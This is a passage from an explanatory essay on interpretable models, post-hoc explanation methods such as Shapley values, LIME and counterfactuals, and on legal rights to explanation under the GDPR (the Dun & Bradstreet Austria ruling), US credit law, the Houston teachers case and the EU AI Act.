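CORELS didn't find the same list every time. Seven of the ten training sets led to versions of one three-rule list, and the other three led to versions of a four-rule list. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

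$$R(\theta) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \leq L(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

Here $F$ contains all the models under consideration, $L$ is the error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest error, and $\theta$ is the extra error one is willing to accept.

The Rashomon set is the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If it is large, it is likely to contain a readable model. Suppose the set contains a complicated function and every function within some distance $\delta$ of it. If every complicated function has a simple one within that distance, the set must contain a simple function too.

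Noise in the outcomes helps make the set large. Of two applicants with identical records, one may repay and the other default, and no model that uses only those records can predict both outcomes correctly. Rudin (2025) adds in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise makes complicated models do worse on new cases. This pushes modellers towards simpler kinds of model, where a larger share of the candidates perform about equally well.

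The argument shows that a readable model probably exists, but not how to find it, and finding the best one can be computationally hard. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods on the same data, which takes little computation. If the methods reach similar accuracy without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

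Such a set also means that a published formula is not the only good account of the data. Breiman imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual checks but lead to different conclusions about how nature works.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, counted such models for the first time for small decision trees. On the COMPAS data, about $10^{12}$ trees scored within a fairly generous 15% of the best one, on a measure that combines errors with a penalty for each leaf. Even among trees within 5% of the best, the number of prior offences was very important in some and much less so in others. The inputs that appear to matter in a published tree therefore depend partly on which tree the researcher chose, as well as on the data.

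This lets people choose a model because it gives the explanation they want. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this "x-hacking" and warns that software encourages it by reporting only one best model. Neural networks have the same problem. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that changing the starting weights or the order of the training data typically produces a different network with almost the same accuracy.

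A person affected by a decision may worry that an equally good model would have led to a different one. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this happens, using records of about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia. Since 2009 these prisons have used RisCanvi, a logistic regression with 43 inputs, to help assess the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative scorecards with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. The points for a given input varied widely between scorecards, but two scorecards picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people.

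The other 30% or so were mostly close to the cut-off, and their predictions depended on which scorecard the prison chose. Earlier studies often found more disagreement, including on the COMPAS data. These scorecards may agree more because Singh and Castillo allowed only those in which signs of higher risk never lower the score and signs of rehabilitation never raise it.

They propose giving each person the lowest score from the 78 scorecards, on the principle that doubt should favour the prisoner. Each score still comes from one readable scorecard, but checking that it is the lowest means working through all 78, so a rule meant to be fair to the individual makes the whole system harder to read.

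### What readability costs in accuracy

The same study compares a readable scorecard with CatBoost, an ensemble of trees that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi. The table gives results for people released in 2019. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders the model identifies and the share of non-reoffenders it clears.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
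|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Single scorecard | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest of 78 scorecards | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

CatBoost beat the scorecard by 2.3 points on the training data but by only 0.7 points on new cases. RisCanvi did poorly partly because it had much less training data, so its result is weak evidence about logistic regression in general. It does show that a model with a readable form can still miss five out of six reoffenders.

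Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. On the 137 datasets that involved predicting a number, the best methods were explainable boosting machines, a kind of GAM, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula of any shape. Ordinary linear regression and its close relatives performed worst. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, most methods performed about equally well.

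The study compares readable methods only with each other, so it can't show how much less accurate they are than the best ensembles or networks. But it shows a trade-off between accuracy and readability among them. The linear formula, the standard example of a model one can print, was among the least accurate for predicting numbers. Symbolic regression was much more accurate, but its formulas can include the sines and roots that people in Virgolin and colleagues' survey found hard to read.

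This helps explain why Breiman thought simplicity and accuracy conflict and Rudin does not. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was grading trees built by a 1984 algorithm that chose one split at a time, and that modern computers can search for much better small trees. Rudin also counts a GAM as simple if it fits on a sheet of paper. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman at the time that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman dismissed this as an exception.

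Images and text, by contrast, are mostly not noisy in Rudin's terms, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. Making a model more complicated can therefore keep improving its performance, and neural networks dominate both fields. Nobody has a readable alternative for general language tasks.

Rudin describes a partial alternative for images, in which networks classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up the similarities, weighted by importance, to reach its answer, so the comparisons are part of the calculation. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But the similarity scores come from earlier layers that nobody can read, so a viewer can see that the network scored two heads as similar, but not why.

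How much accuracy a readable model loses depends more on how noisy the outcome is than on whether the data are images or tables. If a hospital uses X-rays to predict who will be alive in five years, for example, the outcome is noisy and a simpler model might lose little. For noisy outcomes in tables, which include most credit and reoffending data, it makes sense to try a readable model first and to ask anyone who prefers a black box how much accuracy it adds. A readable model helps only if people can use it, though, and the professionals in Bell and colleagues' experiments gained little from seeing one.

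### How explanations after training work

Where a readable model is not available, one can ask for reasons for a single output. Suppose a lender's model gives a default risk in percent:

$$f(a, b) = 10 + 10a + 20b + 30ab$$

Here $a$ is 1 for an applicant with a missed payment and $b$ is 1 for one with a low income, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term is an interaction, which applies only when an applicant has both. The risk is 10% with neither, 20% with only a missed payment, 30% with only a low income, and 70% with both. An applicant with both asks how much each contributed to the risk.

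Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each input its average contribution:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. If the reference is an applicant with neither problem, there are two orders to consider:

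| Order | Missed payment adds | Low income adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 10 | 50 |
| Low income first | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 25 | 35 |

The shares add up to 60 percentage points, the difference between 70% and 10%. Each input gets its own effect plus half of the interaction. With 43 inputs, as in RisCanvi, there would be about nine trillion sets $S$, so software such as SHAP uses samples or shortcuts that depend on the type of model.

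LIME fits a small linear model around the case in question. It creates altered versions of the applicant, asks the original model for the risk of each, gives more weight to versions close to the real applicant, and fits a line to the results. Suppose the applicant has a weight of 1, versions with one fact changed have a weight of 1/2, and the version with both changed has a weight of 1/4. The best linear fit is then

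$$g(a, b) = -3.3 + 30a + 40b$$

This gives the missed payment 30 points and the low income 40. The approximation is fairly close for this applicant, at 66.7% instead of 70%, but it predicts a risk of minus 3.3% for someone with neither problem.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed the decision, rather than dividing the credit for it among the inputs. If the lender refuses everyone above 35%, it could tell the applicant, "Without the missed payment, we would have approved you," or say the same about a higher income. Both statements are exactly true of the model, and neither requires the lender to publish the formula.

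Rudin doubts that counterfactual explanations are good enough for high-stakes decisions. A useful counterfactual gives the applicant the easiest change to make, but the lender rarely knows whether that is saving money or getting a better-paid job. Listing several options would partly solve this. A harder problem is that a counterfactual describes one change that would avoid a refusal but doesn't show the rest of the rule, so an applicant can't tell from it whether the rule is reasonable.

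### Explanations that disagree

The numbers for the same applicant depend on the method and its settings:

| Method | Missed payment | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with an applicant who has neither problem | 25 | 35 |
| Shapley values, compared with low-income applicants, half of whom have missed a payment | 20 | 0 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 30 | 40 |
| Removing one problem and keeping the other | 40 | 50 |

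None of these contains an arithmetic error. The second row attributes nothing to income because everyone in the comparison group also has a low income. The last row shows the actual effect of each change. An applicant who saw the first row might expect a clean payment record to lower the risk by 25 points, but it would lower it by 40.

If a model had only four possible cases, printing its function would show the reader exactly how it decides. With a large model, the reader sees only the share of the decision credited to each factor, and a lender could choose the comparison group that makes its decision look best. Such an explanation should therefore always state what it compares the applicant with.

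Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that two equally good models can lead to different explanations for the same prediction. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of scene understanding, notes that Breiman had already found that importance scores vary between models that predict equally well. Such differences don't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because faithful explanations of two models that use different inputs should differ. The differences are a problem mainly for a scientist who wants to know which inputs matter in the world.

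It is difficult to test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually does. One common kind of test, which Chen and colleagues ran on loan applications, removes inputs in order of their supposed importance. According to *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, the established tests typically need known correct answers or artificial data, or examine only one model, which limits their use on real problems.

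LIME and most uses of Shapley values also rely only on a model's inputs and outputs, so they can't distinguish between two models that always give the same output for the same input but calculate it differently. Circuit tracing, which examines the inside of a network, can in principle distinguish between them, but it takes far more work.

### Testing instead of explaining

Räz reports that the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that the term "interpretability" lacks a clear meaning and doubts that interpretability is an important problem in its own right. People often want it for another purpose, such as knowing that a model is reliable or doesn't discriminate. A bank can check both by testing the model on past cases, without examining its weights.

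How well this works depends on the test. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on some images. The word refers to the type of machine and gives no direct information about the lungs. This shortcut could improve the network's score on images from the same hospitals, but a test at a hospital with different machines could reveal it. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data is harder to detect, because data from any hospital that treats asthmatics the same way would support it, and a test that withheld the treatment would be unethical.

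Tests of overall accuracy also give a rejected applicant nothing to contest. But testing and explaining overlap more than the debate suggests, because a counterfactual explanation is itself a small test, in which someone changes one fact and runs the model again.

Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that scientists can learn about the world from a model they don't understand. Sullivan thinks the main obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it describes, and that the model's complexity matters much less. Räz and Claus Beisbart (2022) reply that such a model gives scientists only a weak kind of understanding of the world. They argue that scientists also need to understand the model to explain why something happens.

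The pneumonia project supports both sides. The researchers needed outside knowledge of hospitals to explain the asthma rule, which is the kind of evidence Sullivan has in mind. But they knew to look for that knowledge only because they had read the rule.

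## Do courts and regulators accept a formula as an explanation?

Someone turned down because of a model's output can demand only the explanation the law allows. The leading European case began in Austria, over the refusal of a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

### A good score and a refusal

A phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that her finances weren't sound enough. Her attempt to find out why led, years later, to the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

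CK relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes alone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

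Dun & Bradstreet calculated the score, but another company refused CK the contract. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score when it decides about a contract. Dun & Bradstreet therefore owed CK an explanation.

The agency told CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Austria's data protection authority ordered it to explain more, and the agency replied that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency still provided nothing new, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the agency had already done enough. CK then took the city to court.

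The information she had received also seemed to be wrong. The agency had sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal indicated that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

CK would have learned very little even from a true statement about equal weights, because she didn't know how the agency turned details such as an address or a date of birth into numbers.

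### What the expert asked for

The Vienna court appointed an expert to help it decide what the agency should hand over. The expert listed four things as a minimum: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

A made-up points table shows what each of these is for. Suppose a phone company accepts customers with at least 55 points:

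| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | under 2 years: 5 | 2 to 5 years: 15 | over 5 years: 25 |
| Time in current job | under 1 year: 5 | 1 to 5 years: 15 | over 5 years: 20 |
| Unpaid bills on record | two or more: 0 | one: 15 | none: 30 |

An applicant who moved a year ago, started a new job in the spring and has no unpaid bills gets 5 + 5 + 30 = 40 points, and the company refuses her. The formula is the sum and the pass mark. She can check the addition with her three values and use the data to see whether the company has the wrong moving date. The intervals let her work out what would have made a difference. More than five years at her address would have brought her to 60 points, but three years would have brought her only to 50.

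Neither the judgment nor the preceding opinion names the type of model Dun & Bradstreet used. But a formula that combines factors, each with fixed values for certain ranges, sounds much more like a scorecard than a neural network, so the case probably concerns the kind of model people usually call transparent.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that the agency was telling the truth. According to Richard de la Tour (2024), the advocate general who advised the Court before it ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the agency was to supply at least 25 comparable cases from the same period, with names, scored by the same rule. If the disclosed formula gave the right score in every case, the agency had very probably used it, because a formula made up afterwards would probably fail on several of them. The drawback is that CK would have received the financial details of at least 25 strangers.

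### What the Court decided

In its ruling of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice first examined the word "meaningful", whose meaning differs between the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean "useful", the Spanish and Polish ones stress importance, and the English and German ones can refer either to how intelligible the information is or to its value. The Court read these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both relevant and easy to understand.

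The argument from purpose carried more weight. People receive this information so that they can give their view on a decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them a genuine right to an explanation. Scholars had disputed for years whether the GDPR contained one.

The Court then said that sending someone a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The complexity of the operations doesn't excuse the company from doing this (paragraph 61). For a credit profile, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person how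 far a change in their data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court didn't use the term.

The experiments described earlier support the Court's scepticism about long formulas. Many participants failed to work out which change would produce a different answer. With an explanation of the kind in paragraph 62, people don't have to work this out themselves.

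The Court also dealt with the contradictory scores. If the agency had never sent CK the profile it gave to the phone operator, she could obtain it as part of her own data. If the profile and the "equal weighting" score really differed, the agency had to explain the difference, including how it had arrived at the result that counted. The right to check the underlying data, such as a moving date, comes from a separate part of Article 15. The Court left it to the Vienna court to decide CK's dispute under these rules.

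### Would a points table pass?

The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says more bluntly than paragraph 59 of the judgment that the mere communication of an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The judgment itself refers to the mere communication of a *complex* formula. "Mere" suggests that a formula may be part of an answer that also contains an explanation, and "complex" suggests that a simple formula might be acceptable even without much else.

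Advocate General Richard de la Tour's opinion supports the first of these readings. He wrote that a company may choose to disclose technical details such as its algorithm, provided that it adds information that lets the person understand the process and the result. The opinion is less helpful on simple formulas because it treats the algorithms used in automated decisions in general as too complex for people without technical expertise, a claim that is hard to defend for a table with three rows.

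A company that sent the applicant the points table above, with her own three values marked and the pass mark stated, would probably meet the Court's standard. The Court rejected formulas because they are not concise and intelligible, but such a table is both. It also shows which data counted and how much, and she can use it to work out how any change in her values would affect the result. The table covers the method, the criteria and their weighting, which the advocate general thought an explanation should include.

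No ruling guarantees this, however, and small changes could make the table fail. The Viennese expert mentioned values that came from an index or from the land register. If "neighbourhood index" replaced "time at current address", the table would be just as short, but the applicant couldn't say why her street had earned 5 points. A longer table could also fail. A scorecard with 43 inputs, like the one in the Catalan prisons, is still only a list of points, but a judge could reasonably find that it is not concise.

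Even a company whose formula would be an adequate explanation doesn't have to disclose it. It can keep the table secret and tell the applicant that she would have been accepted after five years at the same address. The ruling thus treats the formula as one possible way to explain a decision, and often a poor one. CK's expert wanted the formula for another reason, to check whether the explanation was true.

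### An explanation nobody can check

A counterfactual statement is easy to understand but hard to verify. If Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that a different address would have changed the result, she could have tested this only by moving. The agency had already sent her a score that didn't match the refusal, so she had good reason to want evidence.

Richard de la Tour's opinion proposes that the information must be complete enough for the person to verify that it is accurate and that there is an objectively verifiable causal link between the method and the result, but that the company need not disclose its algorithm. It is difficult to see how CK could verify a calculation that she can't repeat, and the expert had reported that only the formula and the values that went into it would let her understand her profile and challenge it.

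The Court omitted the advocate general's condition about verification from its answer. It did require companies to explain the procedure "actually applied", so a false explanation breaks the law, but the person who receives one may never find out.

The judgment's treatment of trade secrets offers a partial solution. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a company's trade secret. The Court held that a country can't decide this in advance for every case. If a company considers the information secret, or if disclosure would reveal other people's data, the company must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

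In CK's case, the Vienna court could obtain the formula and the comparison cases and have its expert check the score, while CK herself might see only the result of the check. The Vienna judges had pointed out in their request to the Court that a person who doesn't get the details can't test or dispute them. But the arrangement is better than a blanket exemption for trade secrets, and it works for formulas that CK couldn't have understood anyway. Its main weakness is that an authority or a court needs the time and expertise to recalculate a score, when the sum at stake may be only €10 a month.

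### Reasons without a formula in American credit law

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must name the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

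The lender doesn't have to show the formula or say in which direction a factor counted. According to the commentary, a notice may state "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant with 40 points would learn that her length of residence had counted against her, but not that the threshold was five years. She would learn more from the explanation in paragraph 62 of the European judgment.

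The commentary also describes how a lender can pick the reasons from a scorecard. It can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who only just passed. Suppose the averages for the phone company are as follows:

| Factor | This applicant | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 5 | 12 | 20 |
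| Time in current job | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Unpaid bills | 30 | 20 | 24 |

She loses the most points on her job when compared with all applicants (9, against 7 for her address), but on her address when compared with those who barely passed (15, against 8 for her job). Both methods are acceptable, so the same refusal under the same published table can have two different main reasons, as with the credit formula earlier.

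Both methods work only if every factor has its own points. Inputs interact in a neural network or a large ensemble of trees, so they don't have separate points. A lender that uses one of these models needs a post-hoc method, such as Shapley values, to produce its list.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises American lenders, said in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use an algorithm for credit decisions if it is too complicated for them to identify specific reasons, and that its complexity is no defence. The European court later took much the same view of complexity. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on a standard form if it was not the real reason. Circulars only interpret the law, and the bureau can withdraw them at any time, as it did with 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend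 on any circular, because it is in the Act and in Regulation B.

### The Houston teachers

The school district of Houston, Texas, rated its teachers with a statistical model that estimated how much each had added to their pupils' test results. The software company SAS ran the model and treated its equations and code as trade secrets. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs, and the district didn't check the scores itself.

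In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers argued that this violated the constitutional guarantee of due process, under which a public employer has to give its staff a fair chance to contest a dismissal. The federal court rejected their argument that it was irrational to use such a model at all. But it allowed the complaint about fair procedure to go to trial, because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. According to their expert, they would have needed the equations, the source code, the decision rules and the assumptions behind them. The district settled later that year, before a trial took place, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as nobody could verify them.

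A short explanation in plain language would not have helped these teachers much. A teacher who suspects a mistake in the calculation cannot check it using a statement like "With better results in your class, we would have rated you effective," even though the statement is true and easy to understand.

The formula and the teacher's own data wouldn't have been enough to check a score either, because each score also depended on the results of other teachers' pupils. An expert needed the data for the entire district. The district explained that correcting one teacher's record would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score. A mistake in a colleague's file could therefore lower a teacher's rating.

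The court considered that if a public employer bases dismissals on a secret calculation that nobody can contest, the proper remedy is to stop the employer from doing so, not to make SAS publish its secrets. This puts the pressure on the organisation that uses the model, which can then ask its supplier for one that outsiders can check.

### Explaining a decision and verifying it

The Houston and European rulings are compatible, even though the first faults a public body for withholding the calculation and the second finds that sending it is not enough. The Houston case was about verification, and the European one was about explanation. An explanation is for the person affected. It has to be short, can leave out most of the calculation, and succeeds if that person can decide what to do next. Verification is for someone with the skills to repeat the calculation, and it fails if even a small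 part is missing, such as a rule for rounding or for filling gaps in the data.

Explaining a decision and verifying it are separate tasks. CK received a description that she could understand but that was apparently false. The cryptographic proofs that Kroll and colleagues propose would verify a decision without explaining it. For a points table with three rows, one sheet of paper does both, because the applicant can do the sum herself. She still can't tell from the sheet whether the company scores everyone else the same way.

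Unlike a teachers' union, a phone customer usually can't hire a statistician, so in consumer cases an authority has to verify the formula. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. They are therefore well placed to examine a formula that a company would never publish.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides its own right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used to assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

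This right doesn't extend to a formula either, and "main elements" may well require less detail than the judgment in CK's case does. But Article 86 also covers a decision that a bank employee makes after reading a score, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

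It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. The Act set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records that amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the text negotiated in May postponed certain obligations for high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for the group that includes credit scoring and recruitment.

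Article 86 is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, not the chapter with the main obligations for high-risk systems. On a literal reading, the postponement doesn't affect it, and people have had the right since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the chapter with the postponed obligations. A company that receives a request before December 2027 will probably argue that the right doesn't yet apply to any system.

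### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR provisions behind CK's case may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a critique from a network of digital rights groups, objects that the package would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

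The member states have accepted only part of this. The Council of the EU's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), accompanied a draft that keeps the prohibition with its limited exceptions but adopts the Commission's point about contracts in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and talks can start once the European Parliament has its own, White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A draft report from two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects Parliament's position in February. Until the institutions agree on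 a text, the law that the Court interpreted in 2025 stays as it is.

None of the main changes that EDRi lists would rewrite the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". A change to the rules on access requests could matter more to someone like CK. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could refuse a request or charge for it if it considers the request abusive, for instance because the person has a purpose other than data protection. This might include a rejected customer who wants evidence for a lawsuit. The Council of the EU's April draft keeps a version of this change but limits the fee and requires the company to tell the person why it refused.

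Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Turki also notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights. Such requests can also provide some of what CK's expert was looking for. If enough drivers or borrowers obtain their own data and scores and consent to pool them, they can use them as comparison cases to test the rule a company says it applies.
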